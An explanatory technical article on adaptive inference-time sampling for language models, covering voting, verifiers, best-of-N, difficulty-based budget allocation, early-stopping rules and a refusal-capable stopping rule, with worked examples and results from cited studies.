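# Adaptive sampling at inference time: setting each query's budget by difficulty, confidence and stakes

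## What does it mean to choose the number of samples for each query?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question gets more or less the same answer every time. Above zero, two runs on the same question can diverge at an early word and produce quite different answers.

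In repeated sampling, developers put the same question to the model ten or a thousand times and return one of the answers. Each complete answer is called a *sample* or *candidate*.

*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) pointed out that most systems that draw several samples per query draw the same number for every query. If that number is ten, a query that the model gets right every time uses nine more samples than it needs, and those nine could have gone to a query on which the model succeeds one time in eight. *Adaptive allocation* means giving different queries different numbers of samples. A rule can fix the number for each query in advance, or it can be a *stopping rule*, which draws a sample or a small batch, checks the result and then decides whether to continue. Both kinds of rule normally have a *cap*, the most samples they may draw for one query.

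### How one answer comes out of many

The simplest method is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason through each question several times, then returned the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This method, called *self-consistency*, is based on the assumption that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it can't be used on essays, which won't match exactly.

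Other methods need a *scorer*, which is anything that rates or accepts candidates without access to the correct answer. Examples include unit tests for code, a second language model acting as judge, and a *reward model*, which is trained to give each candidate a number meant to track its quality. A scorer that estimates whether a candidate is correct is a *verifier*. A system can return a candidate that the verifier accepts and abstain if it accepts none, or it can return the candidate with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N*.

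Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) established the method that later trained verifiers followed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained another model to predict the mark. At test time they drew 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. Some of the training solutions had reached the right answer through bad reasoning, so the marks used to train the verifier were slightly inaccurate.

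### One query, followed all the way through

Suppose the right answer to a shopping problem is 36, and the model gives that answer in 20% of its samples. In another 35%, it answers 48 because it forgets the same discount each time. The remaining 45% are spread over dozens of other numbers.

The *solve rate* of a query is the probability that one sample is correct, which is 20% for this query. A hard query is one with a low solve rate for the model in use, regardless of how difficult a person would find it.

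*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the samples is correct. If samples are independent and each has a 20% chance of being correct, coverage is 20% with one sample, 89% with ten, and almost 100% with fifty.

When the system chooses its answer by vote, drawing more samples makes it more certain that the wrong answer, 48, will beat the correct one, 36. A single sample gives the user a one-in-five chance of the right answer, but a vote over a thousand samples gives practically none, even though about two hundred of them contain correct solutions.

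A verifier does better here. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct candidates (its *true accept rate*) and 10% of wrong ones (its *false accept rate*). Out of 100 samples, about 20 are right and 80 are wrong, so it accepts about 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones. The probability that an accepted candidate is correct, called the *precision*, is therefore 18/26, or about 69%. If the system returns a random accepted candidate, the answer is right about 66% of the time with ten samples and 69% with ten thousand. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general result: for a given query, success under this kind of selection rises towards the precision as the number of samples grows, but never exceeds it. Coverage, meanwhile, keeps rising towards 100%.

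Best-of-N returns only the top-ranked sample, so the average quality of the accepted samples no longer matters. If the scorer overrates some tidy, confident version of the 48 solution, drawing more samples makes it more likely that such a version appears and is selected. If only correct solutions rank at the top, more samples help. Iyengar treats this as an empirical question to be settled for each scorer.

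That leaves *optimization pressure*, which is how far selection moves the returned answer away from what the model would give without selection. Returning one sample at random applies no pressure. Returning the highest-scoring of ten samples applies some, and returning the highest-scoring of a thousand applies much more, because the model would rarely produce that answer on its own. Researchers measure this distance in units called nats, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

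Optimization pressure does no harm if the scorer is perfect, but with an imperfect scorer, true quality rises, peaks and then declines as the pressure grows. This decline is called *over-optimization*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted curves for true quality against KL divergence, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

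### Coverage climbs and the returned answer stays put

The shopping problem is invented, but the gap it shows also appears on real problems, and it is large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to draw 10,000 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tried to pick the right answer by voting, by taking the sample a reward model scored highest, and by weighting the votes with the reward model's scores. Over the same hundredfold increase in samples, the method that improved most gained less than one percentage point, going from 40.50% to 41.41%.

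The models and the reward model are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The distinction is still useful, as is a convenient way to quantify it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the gain that perfect selection would bring over a single sample and measures what share of it the real selector recovers. A single sample solved about 27% of those MATH problems, so the best selector recovered roughly a fifth of the possible gain.

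Results are much better when a program can check the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, Brown and colleagues raised the share of solved issues from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. But they used the same tests to pick the winning candidate and to grade it, so coverage and success were identical by construction. A developer fixing a new bug doesn't have such tests. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests also gave different results on the same code from one run to the next.

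Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting levels off because the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, after which further samples change nothing. They re-analysed a log of 256 samples per problem from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. Only 20% of the problems had a solve rate above one half, but on many of the others the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were too scattered to beat it.

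The gap may be avoidable. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers, including answers the model rarely found, and judged over 90% of them sound, so a better scorer could have used that reasoning to pick out correct answers.

Average solve rates are misleading here too. If the model solved each problem 27% of the time, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculated the actual coverage from the solve rates of the individual MATH problems and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Few problems are close to the average, since some need only one or two samples and others remain unsolved after ten. This variation is the reason to treat problems differently, but it also makes doing so difficult.

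### What can set the budget

A rule needs some signal of which queries should get more samples. One signal is *predicted difficulty*. The system estimates the solve rate from the query itself, before drawing full answers, and sets the number of samples accordingly. Compute-optimal scaling is the best-known version.

Another signal is *confidence observed while sampling*. The system draws a few candidates and stops if they agree, or if a verifier gives one of them a high enough score. On the shopping problem, the first five samples might well be 48, 48, 36, 51, 48. A rule that stops at three matching answers would then return 48, which is wrong. In practice the two signals overlap, since some methods estimate difficulty from the samples as they come in. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* does this across a whole set of queries, shifting samples to the queries most likely to benefit.

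Difficulty and confidence both concern the chance of being right, whereas the *stakes* of a query are the loss from acting on a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of a right one. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares two failures of a coding assistant, a mistake in the documentation and a faulty database migration. A benchmark counts each as one failure, but the documentation mistake may confuse a reader for a minute, while the faulty migration can corrupt production data and take weeks to repair.

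Stakes need their own signal because the dangerous tasks are not reliably the hard ones, at least in SWE-bench Lite. He et al. labelled its 300 tasks by how serious a failure would be and found almost no relation to difficulty, with rank correlations between −0.11 and +0.05 depending on who or what did the labelling. The labels are judgements of likely harm rather than observations of it, made mostly by language models with a human check on 75 tasks. Still, a rule based only on difficulty or confidence will give almost no indication of how much harm a mistake would do.

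### More samples or longer reasoning

A system can also use more compute on a query by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses the common names sequential scaling, for lengthening one chain of reasoning, and parallel scaling, for drawing many, and describes the two as complementary. One long chain gives a single answer, but drawing many creates what Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, call a selection bottleneck, because without access to the truth a noisy judge has to pick the best answer.

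Parallel sampling has done well at raising coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared 40 rounds of self-revision with 10 parallel samples on two open reasoning models, and the parallel samples raised coverage much more for the same number of tokens. One likely reason is that models revising their own work tend to fall back on the same answers, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues. Both results concern prompting a finished model to try again, so they don't show how much a model gains from training to reason at length. Coverage is also only half of what the user needs. A system can combine the two approaches by drawing several samples that each contain a very long chain of reasoning.

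### Where the extra samples go

Many adaptive rules send the most samples to the hardest queries. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, surveyed 221 papers on dividing inference compute between inputs. Among those that allocate repeated attempts, 46 stated how the number of attempts changes with difficulty, and 32 of these gave harder inputs more (a first-pass count that Bae did not verify). The method in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) also ends up drawing more samples on harder problems and for weaker models.

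If the solve rate falls from 20% to 2%, the earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, will accept about two right answers and ten wrong ones out of 100 samples. Its error rates are the same, but wrong answers now far outnumber right ones. This also assumes that the verifier judges hard queries as accurately as easy ones, which is doubtful. Bae reports that most of the learned reward models the study tested on hard problems barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) reports strong gains from adaptive methods on the four easier levels of a MATH test set and weaker gains on the hardest level, and attributes the drop to less reliable verification there. A scorer could also be less reliable on queries unlike its training or calibration data, even when those queries aren't especially hard.

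An adaptive rule may therefore save samples on queries where the scorer is reliable and use more on queries where it is not. The value of such rules depends on whether they select from the most samples on the queries where their scorers are least reliable, and how much accuracy is lost as a result.

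## How is a budget set from a query's predicted difficulty?

Compute-optimal scaling comes from Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They gave a model the same amount of compute for every question and looked for the best way to use it. With a budget of 64 samples, for example, a system can draw 64 separate answers and choose among them, build answers step by step while dropping weak beginnings, or have the model revise a few answers many times. For a question q and a budget N, the aim is to find the settings θ that make a correct answer most likely:

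θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of P(the returned answer is correct, given q, θ and N)

Nobody can compute this for a new question, because it requires knowing the right answer. Snell and colleagues therefore made the settings depend only on the question's difficulty. They took 500 test questions from MATH, drew 2,048 samples for each from Google's PaLM 2-S* model, and sorted the questions by solve rate into five bins, with the easiest in bin 1. For each bin, they found the best settings on half the questions, measured the result on the other half, and swapped the halves.

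These are *oracle* bins because sorting by solve rate requires the correct answers. To sort the questions without those answers, Snell and colleagues used a verifier's average score over the same 2,048 samples.

### What happened in each bin

The verifier in these experiments was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Best-of-N used it only on finished answers, adding up the scores of all samples that reached the same final answer. Beam search used it while building the solutions. It drew several first steps, kept the highest-scoring ones, drew several continuations of each, and repeated this until the solutions were complete. For the same number of samples, beam search therefore optimizes the verifier's score much more strongly.

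Snell and colleagues compared beam search and best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples. On bins 1 and 2, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On bins 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On bin 5, no method made much progress.

They think the verifier already judges most answers in the easy bins correctly, so a stronger search mainly amplifies the irrelevant features that the verifier happens to reward. Some of the selected solutions ended in repeated steps with almost no content, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder questions, the model rarely finds the right answer unaided, so the verifier's guidance helps more.

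Over-optimization appeared on the easy queries here, which is some evidence against the worry that selection does the most damage on hard ones. But every bin had the same budget, so the experiment didn't test a rule that gives hard questions more samples than easy ones. Accuracy on bin 5 was also too low to fall much.

Snell and colleagues nearly matched 64-sample best-of-N with 16 samples by choosing the search method for each difficulty bin. They found a similar reduction when they used difficulty to divide the budget between revising answers and drawing new ones, with 64 samples beating 256. Easy questions did best when the model spent the whole budget on revisions, while hard ones needed a mixture. The verifier-based bins worked about as well as the oracle bins, although they lost some of the benefit at larger budgets in the search experiments.

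Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold saving leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty. That estimate took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget in the study and 128 times the budget of 16 used in the headline comparison. They suggest reusing the samples for the search or training a model to predict difficulty directly.

They first trained a verifier on PRM800K, a public set of human judgements on solution steps written by GPT-4, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's, so they trained a new verifier on PaLM 2's own solutions, estimating the quality of each step by how often the model reached the right answer from there. All the results above depend on a verifier trained on solutions from the model it scored.

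### What the next sample is worth

Snell and colleagues fixed the number of samples in advance and used difficulty to choose a method. A different problem is how to divide a total budget of B samples among a set of queries so as to solve as many of them as possible. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes this as a knapsack problem in which each query gets exactly one level of compute and the total compute must stay within a limit.

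Suppose the system has already drawn N samples for a query with solve rate p. The next sample adds to coverage only if all N earlier samples were wrong, which has probability (1−p)^N, and the new one is right, which has probability p. It therefore raises coverage by p(1−p)^N, a gain that shrinks with every sample drawn.

The system can now set a threshold and draw another sample for a query only while the gain from that sample is at least the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer samples in total, so the system adjusts it until the total fits the budget. In optimization, this threshold is called a Lagrange multiplier. Nguyen (2026) proves in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* that an allocation maximizes expected coverage exactly when a single threshold on gain separates the samples the system draws from those it doesn't.

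At a threshold of 0.01, a query gets another sample only if that sample would raise the chance of solving it by at least one percentage point. The table shows how many samples four queries would get at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

| Solve rate | Samples at a price of 0.01 | Coverage with those samples | Samples at a price of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 98% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 90% | 44 |
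| 0.02 | 35 | 51% | 149 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0% | 322 |

At the higher threshold, the system gives no samples to the query with a solve rate of 0.005, because even the first sample would provide only half the required gain. It divides the 63 samples among the other three queries and can expect to cover about 2.4 of the four, compared with about 2.2 if each of the four got 16 samples.

When a marginal-gain rule accepts a smaller gain per sample, the same nearly hopeless query gets more samples than the other three combined. Whether the rule drops the hardest queries or gives them most of the budget therefore depends on how much compute is available. Nguyen's formula shows the same shift toward harder queries. After every query has had N samples, the next sample is worth most on a query with a solve rate of 1/(N+1), which is 50% after one sample, 10% after nine and 2% after 49.

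Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, also puts the peak at intermediate difficulty when an answer is either right or wrong. In experiments on neural networks that solve routing problems, Bae found that the benefit of moving samples between problems depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty.

The formula assumes the system can recognise a correct answer once it has one. At a price of 0.01, the earlier shopping problem would get 14 samples, for a coverage of 96%, but a vote over them would still usually return the wrong answer, 48. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that, with a weak selector, extra samples can add plausible wrong answers and lower accuracy.

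### Predicting the gain from the query alone

In practice, p must be estimated. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, trained a small predictor to do this before the model writes anything. For their mathematics experiment, they drew 128 answers from Mathstral-7B, a specialised open model, for each of about 15,000 training questions. They recorded the share of correct answers for each question and trained the predictor to estimate that share from the question alone. These nearly two million answers only had to be generated once. Each later prediction takes very little compute, because it uses the model's own internal representation of the query or a lightly modified copy of the model.

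The system then assigns samples one at a time, each to the query with the largest predicted gain, until the budget runs out. Because a query's predicted gain falls with each sample it receives, this procedure finds the best allocation for the given predictions. The system can also give a query no samples and return "I don't know".

On the mathematics questions, the method did only slightly better than equal allocation when the average budget was below eight samples. At larger budgets, it matched equal allocation's success rate with 25–50% less compute. The predictor correctly classified questions as harder or easier than the median 84% of the time.

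On programming contest problems, adaptive allocation helped when the average budget was below eight samples, but at high budgets it did worse than giving every problem the same number. For half of the problems, the model, a version of StarCoder-15B, never produced a correct solution. Damani and colleagues traced the poor results at high budgets to small errors in predicted solve rates near zero. If the true solve rate is 0% and the predictor estimates 1%, more samples seem worthwhile when they aren't. If each sample must raise the expected chance of success by at least 0.001, that problem would get 230 samples, while one that the model solves 10% of the time would get 44.

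A coarser rule worked better. It sorted held-out problems into bins by predicted gain, set one budget for each bin, and applied those budgets to new problems. This grouped the impossible problems with the nearly impossible ones, so a single optimistic estimate had less effect, and the rule beat equal allocation at every budget tested. However, it can exceed the overall budget if new queries differ from those used to set the bins.

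Both experiments counted a query as solved if any of its samples was correct. They checked the programs with unit tests and the mathematics against known answers. The savings therefore apply to coverage, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such a checker will usually be unavailable in practice.

*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar three-bin rule, giving smaller budgets to queries that are easy or probably unsolvable and larger budgets to those that are hard but solvable. Its difficulty predictor was built to choose training problems, and it needed no further training to be reused for inference.

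### Solving for the best budgets, then learning to copy them

Predicting p isn't enough to determine whether a vote will pick the right answer. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of voting directly instead of using the coverage formula. They allowed five budgets (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples) and collected 48 answers per question. To estimate accuracy with four samples, for instance, they split the 48 answers into twelve groups of four and took a vote in each.

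In the first stage of their method, called solve-then-learn, the best budget for each question is the one that maximises

accuracy with b samples − λ × b

where λ is the price per sample. Raising λ can only lower the total cost, so a simple search finds the price that fits a given average budget. For DeepSeek-V3 on MATH, that price was 0.057 for an average of 1.5 samples, 0.021 for an average of two, and 0.008 for an average of three.

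This first stage uses the correct answers, so it can't run on new questions. In the second stage, Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the best budget from 16 features of the question that take little compute, such as its length, how many numbers it contains, and a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

The best budgets gave one sample each to easy questions and nearly hopeless ones, and most of the remaining samples to those in between. Even with an average budget of three samples per question, 69% of the questions for DeepSeek-V3 got one sample and 7% got 16. Going from one sample to 16 raised its accuracy by 5.2 points on level 2 of MATH, 7.2 on level 3 and 2.9 on level 4. The study left out levels 1 and 5, so it has no results for the hardest questions in the benchmark.

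With an average budget of two samples per question, the learned rule scored 56.2% on MATH with DeepSeek-V3, against 51.7% when every question got two. That baseline is weak, because two different answers tie in a vote, and a single sample did just as well as two. At an average of three samples, the learned rule scored 57.5%, a reported advantage of 5.8 points. But three wasn't one of the five allowed budgets, so the fixed baseline still drew only two samples per question. Random budgets averaging three samples scored 53.4%, so about four points is a fairer estimate of the advantage.

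There are also reasons to doubt how well the classifier would work on new questions. In the main results it chose the ideal budget 91–99% of the time. In a separate comparison of classifiers the figure was 82%, compared with 75% for always choosing one sample. The published list of 16 features includes no measure of correctness, yet the analysis of which features mattered most includes the model's accuracy on a single sample. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the classifier did use that feature, a deployed system couldn't, because the correct answer wouldn't be available.

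### Estimating difficulty while sampling

A system can learn from the samples as they arrive instead of training a predictor. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* does this by treating the queries as a *bandit* problem, a standard model of repeated choice in which each choice yields a reward and some information. The basic version draws one sample for every open query, scores it, and closes the query if the score reaches a threshold. It repeats this until the budget runs out or no queries remain open.

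In theory, the saving is large. A query with solve rate p needs about 1/p samples on average to get a correct answer. For ten queries with solve rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, these averages add up to about 29 samples. Giving every query the 10 samples that the hardest one needs on average would use 100. The paper's proof adds logarithmic factors to both totals and assumes that the scorer passes every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one.

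Most of the gain in coverage is lost when a real scorer chooses the answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the method raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's coverage by 10.7 points over equal budgets, with an average of 16 samples per problem. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points when a reward model chose the answers.

Unlike a pricing rule, the basic version also never gives up on a hopeless query, so a query that never passes keeps taking samples until the budget runs out. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* therefore adds an optional cap. On a subset of questions that the model hadn't solved in 16 attempts, the basic rule performed poorly, and a variant that favoured queries with more varied answers did much better. Unsolvable queries often produced incomplete or badly formatted answers, which varied less. The experiment scored answers against the correct ones because the reward model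 was less reliable on questions this hard.

Nguyen has a simpler method for a fixed total budget. The system draws two samples per question and stops there if they agree, then divides the remaining budget equally among the questions where they disagree. With an average of four samples per question, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's mean accuracy over five benchmarks from 59.8% to 62.9%. The system chooses answers by vote, so these gains don't depend on a perfect scorer. But the method treats any question with two matching answers as easy, and when answers disagree, it can't tell whether more samples are likely to help.

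### Choosing reasoning effort instead

Many commercial reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Choosing this setting automatically for each query can also match compute to difficulty, but it is a separate decision from choosing the number of samples. Nguyen likewise distinguishes methods that ration tokens within one response from methods that decide how many responses to draw. SelfBudgeter, an example of the first kind, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to predict a token limit for each query.

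A minimum gain per unit of compute can still set the budget when the system reasons for longer instead of drawing more samples. Zhai and colleagues define a budget broadly enough to include the length of a chain of reasoning. However, the formula p(1−p)^N no longer applies, because it assumes that p stays fixed across attempts, and longer reasoning changes p. Longer reasoning also adds no optimization pressure, because there is only one answer to return.

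### When the predicted gain comes from the scorer

Open-ended conversation has no correct answers from which to calculate a solve rate, so Damani and colleagues used a reward model in their chat experiment. They trained the predictor on the reward model's scores, used the reward model to choose the best answer, and measured success by that answer's score. Adaptive allocation achieved the same average score as equal allocation with up to 10% fewer samples, and with 25–40% fewer on a subset that contained only the queries with the most and least variable scores. These results show that the method is good at raising the reward model's score, but not whether the answers were better, because no independent judge evaluated them.

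An allocator that predicts gains from the spread of scores gives more samples to queries with more variable scores, because it expects the best of several answers to score further above the average. But scores can vary because the answers differ in quality or because the scorer makes errors. Suppose quality varies equally on two queries, and the scorer is exact on the first but makes random errors on the second, with twice the spread of the real differences in quality. If quality and errors both follow normal distributions, the predicted gain from best-of-N is about 2.2 times as large on the second query, but the true gain is less than half as large. The allocator would therefore move samples to the second query, where they help less.

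The same problem affects a verifier that accepts or rejects answers, and it can keep a pricing rule from abstaining. The earlier verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, so it will still accept about 10% of samples on a query that the model can never solve. A system that estimates the solve rate from acceptances will estimate it at 10% and, at a price of 0.01, draw 22 samples. There is then a 90% chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer. With the true solve rate of zero, the system would have drawn no samples and could have abstained.

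Errors in the other direction leave easy queries with too few samples. The automatic checker in Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment at first rejected many correct answers because of their format, such as "x=2" where the answer key had "2". The predictor learned to rate these questions as nearly impossible, so the allocator gave them very few samples. Damani and colleagues added a language model to check the rejected answers again, which fixed most of the errors but let through a small number of wrong answers.

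Predictors trained on verified answers avoid this circularity, at least on questions like those in their training data. Damani et al. and Zhai et al. both tested their predictors on questions from the same datasets they used for training. When a query is unlike its training data, the predictor has to estimate difficulty without comparable examples, and the query may be just as unlike the training data of the scorer that later chooses among the samples.

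## When can sampling stop because the answers agree?

A system can also set the budget by checking whether the samples agree. If the first several answers all match, a vote over 40 samples would very probably return the same answer, so the system can stop sampling. Adaptive-Consistency (2023) and early-stopping self-consistency (2024) started this line of work.

### Stopping on a unanimous window

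Early-stopping self-consistency (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Escape Sky-High Cost*) is the simpler of the two. It draws samples in small groups called windows. If all the answers in a window match, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it draws another window. If it reaches the cap without a unanimous window, it takes a vote over all the answers it has drawn.

The experiments used windows of eight samples and a cap of 64 on MATH, and windows of five and a cap of 40 on the other datasets. Each table cell gives the average number of samples drawn, then the accuracy with the full vote and with early stopping.

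| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.4 (60.3% → 60.3%) | 52.4 (50.0% → 50.0%) | 62.5 (7.7% → 7.7%) |
| GSM8K | 8.0 (89.3% → 89.3%) | 14.7 (85.7% → 85.7%) | 31.2 (21.8% → 21.7%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 9.3 (87.2% → 87.2%) | 11.7 (78.1% → 78.1%) | 11.8 (67.7% → 67.7%) |
| StrategyQA | 7.2 (81.7% → 81.7%) | 8.5 (75.9% → 75.7%) | 11.0 (63.2% → 63.0%) |
| Last Letters | 6.3 (95.0% → 95.0%) | 8.8 (83.2% → 83.2%) | 34.7 (23.3% → 23.3%) |
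| Coin Flip | not run | 13.0 (99.5% → 99.5%) | 14.9 (59.1% → 59.0%) |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. The savings ranged from 84% for GPT-4 on Last Letters, a task that involves joining the last letters of words, to 2% for Llama-2 on MATH, where eight answers in a row almost never matched.

Comparing early stopping with the full vote exaggerates its benefit, because most of the full vote's samples add little accuracy. Li and colleagues also ran a fixed vote with the same average number of samples as early stopping. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, that is about eight samples per question, and the fixed vote scored 89.1%, only 0.2 points below early stopping. Early stopping's advantage over the matched fixed vote was under one point in every case except Llama-2 on StrategyQA, where it was 1.8. Simply drawing eight samples instead of 40 would therefore have achieved most of the 80% saving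 on GSM8K.

The samples in a window can also all agree on an answer that isn't the model's most common one. The second most common answer has a probability of at most one half, so its chance of filling a given window is at most 1 in 256 for a window of eight and 1 in 32 for a window of five. A query can go through eight windows, which gives this several chances to happen, but it is likely only when the two leading answers are almost tied.

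### Testing the lead after every sample

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, checks after each sample instead of waiting for a window. Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b. The rule considers only these two answers and treats the leader's true share of their votes as an unknown number q, which could at first be anything from 0 to 1. It then calculates the probability that q is above one half, given the votes so far:

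P(q > ½) = ∫ from ½ to 1 of qᵃ(1−q)ᵇ dq ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of qᵃ(1−q)ᵇ dq

Sampling stops once this probability reaches 0.95, or at the cap of 40 samples. Four matching answers are enough if there are no others, since the probability is then 0.97. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two.

A fuller version of the test compares all the answers seen so far, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that the two-answer version performed about as well and ran much faster. For code, they compared the programs' outputs on a set of test inputs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

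On average across 17 datasets and three models, the rule used 3.3 times fewer samples and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples instead of 40 and scored 76.2% instead of 76.4%. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, needed about 22.

A threshold of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that the leader is the model's most common answer 95% of the time, as Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) point out in *Strategic Self-Consistency*. One reason is that the rule checks after every sample and stops at the first high value, so a chance run of matching answers has many opportunities to end the sampling. They describe an alternative called PPR-1v1, which guarantees a chosen error rate however often it checks. At an error rate of 5%, it needs eight matching answers to stop on a question with two possible answers, and twelve on one with ten.

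### Why close votes are expensive

So far, a hard query has meant one with a low solve rate. But a vote is hard to settle when the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers is small. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, its solve rate is zero, but four samples settle the vote. If it gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, its solve rate is fairly good, but the vote could stay close for hundreds of samples.

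Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) show in *Which Answers Agree?* that you generally can't determine the accuracy of a vote from a log that marks each sample right or wrong but doesn't record which answers matched.

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples. If the gap is Δ, the leader is ahead by about nΔ votes after n samples, while the chance variation in that lead grows in proportion to √n. For the lead to be unlikely to be due to chance, nΔ has to be several times √n, so n has to be some multiple of 1/Δ².

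Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, prove for questions with two possible answers that no stopping rule can improve on this rate. To identify the more common answer with an error rate of δ, any rule needs on average at least

c × ln(1/δ) ÷ Δ²

samples, where c is a constant. For an error rate of 5%, the standard calculation for this kind of test gives about 8 samples at a gap of 0.4, 130 at a gap of 0.1 and 530 at a gap of 0.05. These are minimums even for a rule that knows the size of the gap beforehand.

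Settling a close vote helps only if the correct answer is going to win it. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) works out the ideal sampling budget when the correct answer's position in the vote is known. The budget is small when the correct answer is far ahead, largest when it has a modest lead, and at the minimum when it is behind, because more votes can't make it win. A real stopping rule can detect that two answers are close but not which one is correct, so it uses just as many samples on close votes that the correct answer is going to lose.

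### Moving samples to the close votes

Later methods, including the two-sample method from the previous section, use the vote margin to divide samples among queries. Nguyen found that the two-sample method's gains came mostly at average budgets of about four to eight samples per question.

*Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) starts with 16 samples per question and adds blocks of 32 until the leading answer is at least 12 votes ahead or the question reaches 512 samples. This raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.3%. In a smaller test, it added 16 samples to each of the 201 questions with a margin of six votes or fewer. The winning answer changed on 33 of them, 29 of which had started with a margin of two or less. So small margins identify unstable votes, although the added samples can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

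*PETS* (2026) also divides a total budget among questions. Its stated target is the chance that a limited vote returns the same answer as an unlimited one. Because this target doesn't measure correctness, an allocation that reproduces a wrong answer from the unlimited vote counts as a success.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that the earlier rules keep only the final answer from each line of reasoning, although the model has computed a probability for every possible answer at that point. Its alternative uses all of these probabilities. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) develops another Bayesian rule for the same problem.

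### A rule that can decline to answer

All these rules return an answer even when they reach the cap with the vote nearly tied. Budget-Aware Refusal Sampling (BARS) can refuse instead. The user sets a budget and a target error rate. After each sample, BARS estimates the gap between the two leading answers, with a margin of uncertainty.

If the low end of the estimate is above a set threshold, sampling for that query can stop early. It stops once a certain number of answers in a row match, and the rule then returns the most common answer over all the samples. The target error rate determines how many answers in a row must match.

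If the estimate hasn't cleared the threshold after a set number of samples, the rule checks whether the rest of the budget could settle the vote. With K possible answers, N samples left and a low-end gap of d, it requires

(K − 1) × e^(−Nd²/2) ≤ target error rate

If this holds, the rule uses the remaining samples and returns the winner, which is the budgeted vote. If it doesn't, the rule refuses and reports that the question is infeasible within the budget. The condition is demanding, requiring 185 more samples with three possible answers, a low-end gap of 0.2 and a target of 5%. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments never reached the budgeted vote, so BARS always either stopped early or refused.

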